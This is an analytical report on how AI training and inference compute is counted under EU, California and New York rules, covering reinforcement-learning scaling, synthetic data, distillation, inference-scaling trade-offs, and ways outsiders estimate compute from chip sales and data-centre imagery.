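The comparison overstates what training alone achieved, because o1 also uses much more computation on each answer. OpenAI has not confirmed which base model it used or how much compute the extra training took. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison, of one known base model before and after RL. It scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 RL steps. The RL used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Part of this improvement also came from the model learning to write longer answers.

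These gains are large enough to matter to a regulator. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1, the finished model in the same family, matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is about a third of the EU's threshold.

Reasoning training was also growing much faster than pre-training in 2025. Epoch AI put its growth at tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training used 10% as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase would make the two equal. AI companies rarely publish the split, but at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pre-training. Growth cannot continue at the earlier rate much beyond that point, because another tenfold increase would require a much larger data centre or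 a much longer run. The earlier rate amounts to roughly a thousandfold a year, and no developer can expand its computing capacity that quickly.

### Whether the gains continue

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL scales badly, and that its early gains seemed to need little compute only because developers had started with so little of it. His evidence came mostly from OpenAI's charts. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed AIME scores rising with RL compute in one chart and with the computation spent on each answer in another. The company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from about 26%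 to 88% as RL compute increased ten-thousandfold.

Both RL charts imply a gain of about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in RL. The cost of that gain depends entirely on where the developer starts:

- from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training, or by about 9%;
- from 100% to 1,000%, it rises from 2 to 11 times pre-training, or 5.5-fold.

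Epoch AI's finding that RL yields more per operation than pre-training is consistent with Ord's claim that RL scales poorly, because Epoch AI looked at the early part of the curve, where gains take little compute, and Ord was mainly concerned with the later part.

Ord also argued that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer answers useful, and that someone then has to pay for those answers every time they use the model. His critics replied that this understates RL's benefit, because a model without RL eventually stops improving however long it works, and RL seems to raise that limit. One critic doubted that Grok 4's pre-trained version could match Grok 4 even if it worked a hundred times longer. He also expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last. Ord accepted that RL would keep helping, but held that developers could no longer increase it at almost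 no cost.

A more technical objection concerns Ord's explanation for the poor scaling, that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training. If RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift sideways but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as it proceeded. The measurements could be right even if this explanation is wrong, but they come from unlabelled charts of one kind of mathematics test, which is weak evidence for a general law.

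The cost argument is more secure, since it needs only the assumption that gains are roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute. It also rules out an easy repair to the compute count. A regulator might want to weight each stage by its usefulness, so that

weighted compute = pre-training + w × RL

On Ord's curve, an operation of RL is worth a hundred times more when RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute than when it equals pre-training compute, so no single weight w for RL compute is right. Epoch AI adds that the value of reasoning training probably depends on how good the base model and the reward model are, and nobody has measured these interactions well.

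If the curve holds, a plain total of training compute misleads most while a new training method still uses little compute. Once further gains require much more compute, that compute shows up in the total again. This may already be happening with RL, but regulators would face the same problem with the next method that needs little compute.

### What the law counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the broadest count. They interpret "cumulative amount of computation", the quantity to which the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly updates its parameters. This appears to cover the compute used to generate attempts during RL as well as the compute used for the updates that follow.

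Developers must also count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. A developer that merges the parameters of several models adds together the compute used to train them.

The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train a teacher model or a reward model, run failed experiments or safety tests, or generate publicly accessible synthetic data. It excludes the last of these because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

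The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. As of late August 2026, the Commission's publication page showed no changes to them since July 2025.

US rules have used a higher threshold and a narrower count. The executive order that President Trump revoked required reports for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the order counted compute for pre-training and post-training but not for synthetic data. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and defines the count in slightly more detail. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

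New York went further in the first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under that law as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new definition comes nearly word for word from California's law. When the amended law takes effect in January 2027, it will not cover a small model on the basis that it was distilled from a larger one.

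That simplified compliance for companies working in both states. The old clause would also have been hard to apply, because a regulator would have had to establish where a model's training data came from and decide whether the student's capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's. But it addressed a problem that counting only the student's own training compute cannot solve. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers disclose which models theirs learned from. Regulators would then not have to divide up the teacher's compute, but they would have to rely on developers to report honestly.

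### One model under five rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. A teacher model with one trillion active parameters generates 7.5 trillion of those tokens, which the company keeps private. The new model then generates 20 trillion tokens of RL attempts, a 50-billion-parameter reward model scores them, and the company trains the new model on all of the attempts. These proportions are invented, except that generating the synthetic data takes 25% as much compute as pre-training, as it did for phi-4.

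| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | US-style count | EU count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| RL attempts and updates | 8 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Running the reward model | 2 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Unclear | Probably |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 1 trillion × 7.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
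| Training the reward model | 6 × 50 billion × 3 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 1 trillion × 50 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 | No | No |

The US-style count comes to 9.2 × 10^25, or 9.4 × 10^25 if it includes running the reward model. The EU count is 1.09 × 10^26. Counting everything in the table would give 4.1 × 10^26. Assuming that the teacher cost more than $100 million to train, the laws treat the model as follows.

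| Rule | Count | Threshold | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 9.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| California SB 53 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| New York, original RAISE Act | 9.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 and over $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Yes, through its teacher |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 9.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| EU AI Act | 1.09 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes |

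The EU would cover this model under any counting rule, because its threshold is ten times lower. But the EU's counting method would also put the model above the US threshold, while the US methods put it just below. The counts can also fall on opposite sides of the EU's own threshold. If the company cut every token count to a tenth, the EU count would be 1.09 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the US-style count would be 9.2 × 10^24, just below it.

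The company could then bring its smaller model below the EU threshold by publishing the synthetic data. The compute used to generate that data would no longer be counted, which would leave a count of 9.4 × 10^24. The model would be the same, and rivals would have the data too.

The difference between the counts is also smaller than the error the Commission allows. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. For an estimate of 1.09 × 10^25, that range runs from about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. Some allowance is necessary because developers have to estimate before training is complete. But near the threshold, an honest developer's choice of method can determine whether the estimate falls above or below it.

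The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to count when the data comes from another company's model. Estimating the compute for the forward passes requires the model's number of active parameters, which its owner may keep secret. Microsoft, for example, used GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have another reason to leave them out of its declaration.

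A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter, so Epoch AI does not conclude from such problems that governments should abandon compute. The invented model causes trouble because its compute is so close to 10^26, and most real models will be further from any threshold. The teacher is the more serious omission, because including it changes the total by a factor of four, and larger teachers leave more compute uncounted.

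### Where a training run begins and ends

All these rules depend on being able to identify a model and its training history. That was reasonable when a company pre-trained a model, adjusted it briefly and released it. But a company may now put one base model through several rounds of RL, sell the results under different names and use some of them to help train the next base model.

The European Commission acknowledges that techniques such as distillation and merging parameters make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It counts from the start of the large pre-training run and treats everything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model, so the total rises with further training. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the EU threshold a year later after more RL, and the developer has to watch for that and notify the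 Commission within two weeks.

Compute is harder to count when a developer trains several versions from one base model. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, then 2 × 10^24 on RL to produce a programming version and, separately, 2.5 × 10^24 to produce a general assistant. Neither version has had more than 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But if everything downstream of one pre-training run is one model, as the Commission says, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer is over the threshold. If the developer merged the two sets of parameters, the total would clearly apply. While they remain separate, the guidelines can be read either way.

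The count of training compute restarts with each new pre-training run. A developer can improve a new model by having its old model write training data for it. The compute used to generate that data counts towards the new model's total, but the compute used to train the old model does not. If the developer continued training the old base model instead, all the earlier compute would still count. Two equally capable models from the same company could therefore have very different legal compute totals, even if total spending on them was similar.

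Repeated training also weakens one of compute's main advantages as a signal, that developers know the amount in advance. The Commission asks them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. When later stages added only a few per cent, the compute planned for pre-training was nearly the total. If RL now takes as much compute as pre-training, a company can decide on half of the total after seeing how well the base model performs.

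Different rules apply when somebody else does the retraining. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model already classed as posing systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. It says that few modifications may currently be that large and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

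R1-Zero suggests that the one-third threshold is too high, because its AIME score rose sharply after RL that used only about a fifth of the base model's compute. The rule did not apply to DeepSeek, which was modifying its own model. An outside company that did the same to a downloaded model would fall below the threshold, despite changing the model's capabilities far more than most fine-tuning does. The threshold would not flag such a company, but the Commission could still hold it responsible, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

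Under SB 53, the compute count for a model includes its original training run. But AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. This seems to exempt someone who only lightly adjusts a very large open model. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

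### What outsiders can still estimate

When most compute went into pre-training, an outsider could estimate the total fairly well by finding or guessing the number of parameters and tokens. For RL, the outsider also needs the number of problems, the number and length of the attempts at each, the proportion of attempts the developer discarded, and the size of any reward model. The finished product doesn't reveal any of these. Counting chips and hours does not help much either, because the same chips can generate RL attempts and answer customers, which are the same kind of work.

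Outside estimates of training compute for OpenAI's reasoning models involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI was not certain which base model o1 came from, had no public figure for the additional compute, and described its estimates for the later o3 as speculative. Errors in estimating RL compute mattered little while RL was under 10% of the total. If RL is half the total, an RL estimate that is off by a factor of three puts the estimated total at either two thirds or twice its true value.

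Even a perfect outside estimate might not show whether a company should have notified the Commission. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them and leaves out synthetic data, so its method is closer to the American rules than to the EU's. For the invented model, it would give about 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the EU's count is 1.09 × 10^26. Anyone using a public database to check compliance will misjudge some models near the threshold.

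Regulators can obtain better figures than the public can. A developer notifying the European Commission must give its estimate of training compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. The EU's system for submitting these documents is confidential, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

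California requires less: a developer must publish a transparency report with a new frontier model, but the report does not have to include a compute figure. It covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest companies must also include a summary of risk assessments. A reader can infer that the developer puts the model's training compute above 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the total is twice or twenty times that.

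California may revisit its definition of a frontier model. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The department has to consider how simple the test is, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Including the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models would bring the count closer to what produces capability, but the count would be harder to verify because it would rely on more information that only the developer has.

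## Computation spent when a model is used

Legal counts of training compute exclude the computation a model uses to answer users. This mattered little until 2024, because models usually answered straight away and getting better answers meant waiting for a better model. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it give better answers when they work for longer, which researchers call inference scaling or test-time scaling. This improves performance without changing the model's parameters, so the recorded training compute stays the same.

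### How extra computation improves an answer

A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so

inference compute per answer ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The computation spent when using a fixed model can increase only if the model processes more tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways to make the extra tokens useful, including longer deliberation, repeated samples, search over partial solutions and verification.

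Longer reasoning helps because a model uses its earlier tokens to produce each new one. A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation on the problem. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can build on them, detect a contradiction and start again.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

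1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But problems vary in difficulty, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting a model's average success rate into this formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose the model solves half the problems 2% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

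Someone also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. That is easy for a program that must pass automatic tests or a mathematical proof that software can check. For an essay or a research plan, a person or another model has to choose, and if they judge poorly, generating more samples eventually stops helping.

With tool use, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program. Other software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model can then use facts it never learned in training, or test its work. Each round takes more tokens, but the search engine or program does part of the work.

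### Ord's two arguments

Toby Ord has made two separate arguments that inference scaling threatens compute thresholds. He published them in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and eight months later in a revised report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

His deployment argument is that heavy inference could let a model below a threshold perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute than usual and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb for such conversions:

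effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For the example, this gives 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or slightly under 10^27 FLOP. Ord took the 0.7 from earlier work suggesting that ten times more inference is worth between about three and ten times more pre-training. That range would put the example between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. He acknowledged that many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, though developers were raising that limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

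The laboratory argument concerns inference that a developer uses to make training data. A model that reasons at length produces better answers than it could give immediately. The developer trains a new model to give those answers without the reasoning, then lets the new model reason at length to produce even better ones. Ord calls this cycle iterated distillation and amplification.

The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to learn the board game Go without studying human games. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. DeepMind strengthened the program's play by running the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. After 25,000 games played with this search, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. This improved the network's play without search, which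 in turn improved the searches it guided, and DeepMind repeated the process.

Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. When it stopped improving after 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

If the same cycle worked for language models, a developer could produce a series of equally large models, each more capable than the last. If the developer pre-trained each model from scratch, the legal count of compute would restart each time, so compute would be a poor measure of the models' increasing capability.

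### How far inference can replace training

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) is the main source for the deployment argument's exchange rates between training and inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to published results for several techniques, including repeated sampling on programming problems and search in the board game Hex. Their estimates vary with the kind of task.

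| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The estimate for most language tasks excludes tasks that need a specific fact or skill, because thinking for longer can't help a model recall something it never learned.

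Ord's example requires a thousandfold reduction in training compute. In the table, only tasks whose answers are easy to check allow that, and they need at least 100,000 times more inference, not 10,000. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen reductions this large only in programming and formal mathematics. They also had little confidence in the estimate, because it extrapolated a curve over twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics test extra samples eventually stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* also limits the trade-off to a range, often a few orders of magnitude.

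Even a tenfold saving in training compute could cause problems for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At these rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained at the threshold on most language tasks by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute. On reasoning tasks, it might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson also suggested that hacking could be one of the few important tasks where solutions are easy to check, which would put a capability that worries governments in the last row of the table.

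Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give almost the same rates: two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about two of training compute, or five to six can replace three to four in mathematics and coding. They took these rates from the 2023 report, which Villalobos co-wrote, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They also add some measurements. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times more samples helped as much as five times more training compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which matches Ord's figure. On a programming benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

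Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators convert unusually heavy inference into equivalent training compute and add it to a model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10^15. They treat it as a 10^26 FLOP model, which puts it above the EU threshold. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude when it is four, but the error doesn't change the result, because outside mathematics and coding they expect gains to level off once extra inference has replaced about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

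This recommendation would be hard to apply because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how each person uses the model. The Forethought essay raises this objection to including inference in a threshold, since current thresholds regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses. The developer of a downloadable model cannot know how much inference compute strangers will use. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that in mathematics and coding, where the savings are largest, regulators might have to watch hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP.

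### Newer data from reasoning models

The 2023 estimates predate reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same trade-off in newer results. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He wanted to know whether inference scaling would undermine that limit.

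Ruiloba Portilla took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He used four tests: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote and averaged the ten highest scores in each band. He then repeated this within groups of models with similar training compute, and within groups of models released in the same half-year.

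In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that the best performance still requires both training compute and compute spent during use, and that training compute thresholds remain useful.

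The flattening doesn't establish a limit on what a determined user could get from a small model. Scores on these tests can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink eventually. The curves also compare different models in each band rather than following one model as its token budget grows, and some models that write a lot may simply be inefficient. The analysis also leaves out generating many answers and choosing the best, the technique with the largest savings in the 2023 estimates.

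Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure also needs correcting. He reports that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. The figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million:

1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4

log(14.4) ≈ 1.16

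An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens. The published counts support 1.16.

Even that figure measures tokens, while a smaller model uses fewer operations for each token. Under the usual way of minimising training compute, a developer with ten times more compute uses about 3.2 times more parameters and 3.2 times more data. If the models in this comparison differ by the same ratio, then

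extra inference compute ≈ 14.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 4.5 times

So a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute if the model used four or five times more computation per answer. Ruiloba Portilla describes his result as consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson, but they estimate 10 to 100 times more computation for most language tasks, measured in FLOP. In the same units, his data imply that replacing training with inference takes less extra computation than they estimated, which makes the result less reassuring for thresholds. He lists using tokens instead of FLOP as a limitation but doesn't correct for it.

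The corrected figure is still rough, partly because the size ratio can vary widely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as its smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion compared with 3.6 billion). With that ratio, 14.4 times more tokens would mean about ten times more inference compute. Each band for training compute also covers a factor of about three, so if the two bands start a factor of ten apart, models in them could differ in training compute by anything from 3 to 30 times. The calculation also uses only one score on one test, and relies on estimates of training compute for most of the closed models.

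The gpt-oss models also allow a comparison between two systems that one company released on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. The tests on which the larger model gained more were mostly the harder ones, though each comparison used only two reasoning-effort settings per model.

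Ruiloba Portilla argues from this that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, lengthy tasks, but his data suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each increase in tokens, the smaller one falls further behind as both work for longer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical paper on choosing among sampled answers, reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra inference helps more than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If the same holds for real systems, compute thresholds are most reliable for the most difficult capabilities, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for this.

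### Why a few answers are cheap

The compute needed for each answer also limits the deployment argument, but mainly for companies with many customers. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times more inference compute, one answer takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on a single H100 at 30% utilisation. A million such answers would take twice as much compute as training the model.

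A company that expects millions of requests will usually do better to train a stronger model than to use more inference on each answer. Ord calculates that when deployment accounts for most of a company's compute, using ten times more compute for training raises the total only about threefold, because the resulting model has about three times as many parameters to run. Using ten times more inference per answer raises the total nearly tenfold. For somebody who needs only a few answers, extra inference takes far less compute than a new training run. Ord's example is a person seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon.

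Computation spent during use matters less for a relative threshold than for an absolute one. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so a regulator looking for the most capable models can still watch the largest training runs. But heavy inference may give a model a particular capability that it lacked at release, without further training.

### Evidence for the laboratory cycle

Most of the evidence for Ord's laboratory argument is indirect. The cycle needs enormous amounts of model-written text, so it becomes more practical as running a model gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found two trends toward lower running costs.

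Developers have been training smaller models on more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the standard reference point, found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Researchers call training well past that ratio overtraining. Meta, for example, trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 per parameter. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the extra data lets a developer shrink the model without lowering its quality, so each token takes less compute to process. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model sizes, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, have been falling by about 42% a year. The spread of mixture-of-experts models may explain part of that fall, since he counts only the parameters active on each token.

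Inference prices have fallen too. Ruiloba Portilla tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, accounting for the number of tokens each model generated. Across these scores, the median decline in cost was a factor of 73 a year. An average weighted by the precision of each trend gives a factor of 32,000, but this drops to 27 if one score is excluded, where the very expensive o1 distorts the trend. Prices are clearly falling fast, but the rate is very uncertain.

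These trends would make the cycle cheaper, but developers have good reasons to pursue them anyway. Any company with many customers wants a model that is cheap to run. Roberts and colleagues show that overtraining also helps when users sample a model repeatedly. They used 106 small models to predict the best model size and quantity of training data for a fixed total of training and inference compute. They then compared models trained with the same amount of compute, giving each as many attempts as the same inference budget allowed. A model with 37 million parameters got 27 attempts at each question, while one with 455 million got about two. When asked to predict the last word of a passage, the smaller model found the right word 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%.

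Overtrained models were still the better choice after fine-tuning, although the ideal amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large models. They also may not carry over to tasks without a reliable check, because the scoring counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Still, the results show that a developer planning only for deployment could choose the same kind of model that the laboratory cycle needs.

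Another weakness of the price data as evidence for the cycle is that they track the cost of matching an earlier model's score. To improve on its best model, a developer needs answers better than that model normally gives, which means running it for much longer than usual. Those answers can stay expensive even as last year's level of performance becomes almost free. The falling prices are more relevant to developers who are behind and want to train on answers of a quality the leaders have already reached.

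Direct evidence would be a series of models of similar size, each trained on the previous model's long-reasoning answers, with scores rising from one model to the next even when they answer immediately. A developer could run that comparison, but outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to train o3. If true, that would be only one round of this process, and it wouldn't show whether the gains continue over many rounds, as they did for AlphaGo Zero.

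Go was also an unusually favourable case, because the rules settle who has won. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way, but much other work lacks such a check, and training on flawed answers could pass the flaws on to the next model. Ord lists other possible obstacles, including gains that run out quickly and a need for ever larger models. He is more doubtful in his October 2025 report than in the original essay, adding that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models and that this "should give pause regarding its usefulness".

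### What each scenario means for regulators

The GovAI report describes what would happen if companies put most of their additional compute into deployment, or if they put most of it into training. According to the report, companies will probably do some of both, but the two extremes call for different responses.

If the compute goes into deployment, powerful models will reach fewer people at first. A company whose newest model needs 100 times as much compute to run can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them. Stolen or openly published models would be less useful to anyone who wanted to run them at scale, but more dangerous if used for a few harmful tasks. Companies could also spread the computation over more sites, which would make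 it harder to track new models by monitoring the largest data centres.

Ord's Forethought essay warned that inference scaling could break the whole threshold approach, but the later version, the GovAI report, says that it complicates the approach and that regulators need not abandon it. The report advises testing models with plenty of inference compute, because a quick answer may understate what a determined user could achieve. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Such tests could also give early warning, since Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that an expensive version of today's model can preview what will be widely available later.

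Another option is a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover Ord's example but make the rule more complicated. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model on that basis, but Ord notes that California's SB 53 does not.

If companies use the compute for training instead, the outcome depends on whether the cycle works. They might use inference only to write better data for the next large pre-training run. Ord thinks that would mainly allow growth in training compute to resume, and thresholds would then work much as before. A working cycle would be harder to regulate, because each round could take much less time than a new pre-training run and the company might never release its strongest model.

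The EU's count would include much of the computation in such a cycle, and the total could easily pass 10^25 FLOP. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could keep improving a model for its own use while outsiders judged its progress by an older product. Ord therefore sees a case for regulating companies instead of individual models, and for requiring them to disclose what their internal systems can do.

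## What can be seen from outside a data centre

A company that keeps its strongest model private still has to run it on chips, in a building that draws power and gives off heat. Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities without the company's help, which makes them attractive as signals when developers disclose little about their training.

### Chip production, sales and customs records

Chip sales give the widest view. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes Epoch AI's database of chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The database counts each chip as the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same peak speed, and by January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million. Chip makers often don't publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and a 1% error in the total would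 be 150,000 H100s.

Analysts can use the supply of a scarce component to estimate the most a manufacturer could produce, even when the manufacturer publishes nothing. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has far less of it than NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. An analyst could therefore badly misjudge the amount of smuggling and still correctly identify which company can supply more compute.

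Customs records can show chips crossing a border, but only in declared shipments, and tariff codes usually cover broad classes of computer equipment rather than particular chips. Ansari notes that US export controls on AI chips provide no way to detect diversion through third countries or to check who uses a chip after its sale. Customs records can't do either of these things. The error in a chip count based on these records depends largely on the amount of smuggling, which they can't show.

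Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make the chips, while secret sites may be hard to find and can increasingly work together as one. But their approach needs inspectors or secure chips to confirm where the hardware is, and an outsider with neither has to look for the buildings.

### Construction and cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates the size of individual data centres for its Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched in November 2025. Researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

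Satellite images are useful for tracking construction. Free images with ten-metre pixels can show land clearing and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used these and sharper images to follow a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original target of opening by September 2025 was unrealistic.

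To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts its cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to roughly match its power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

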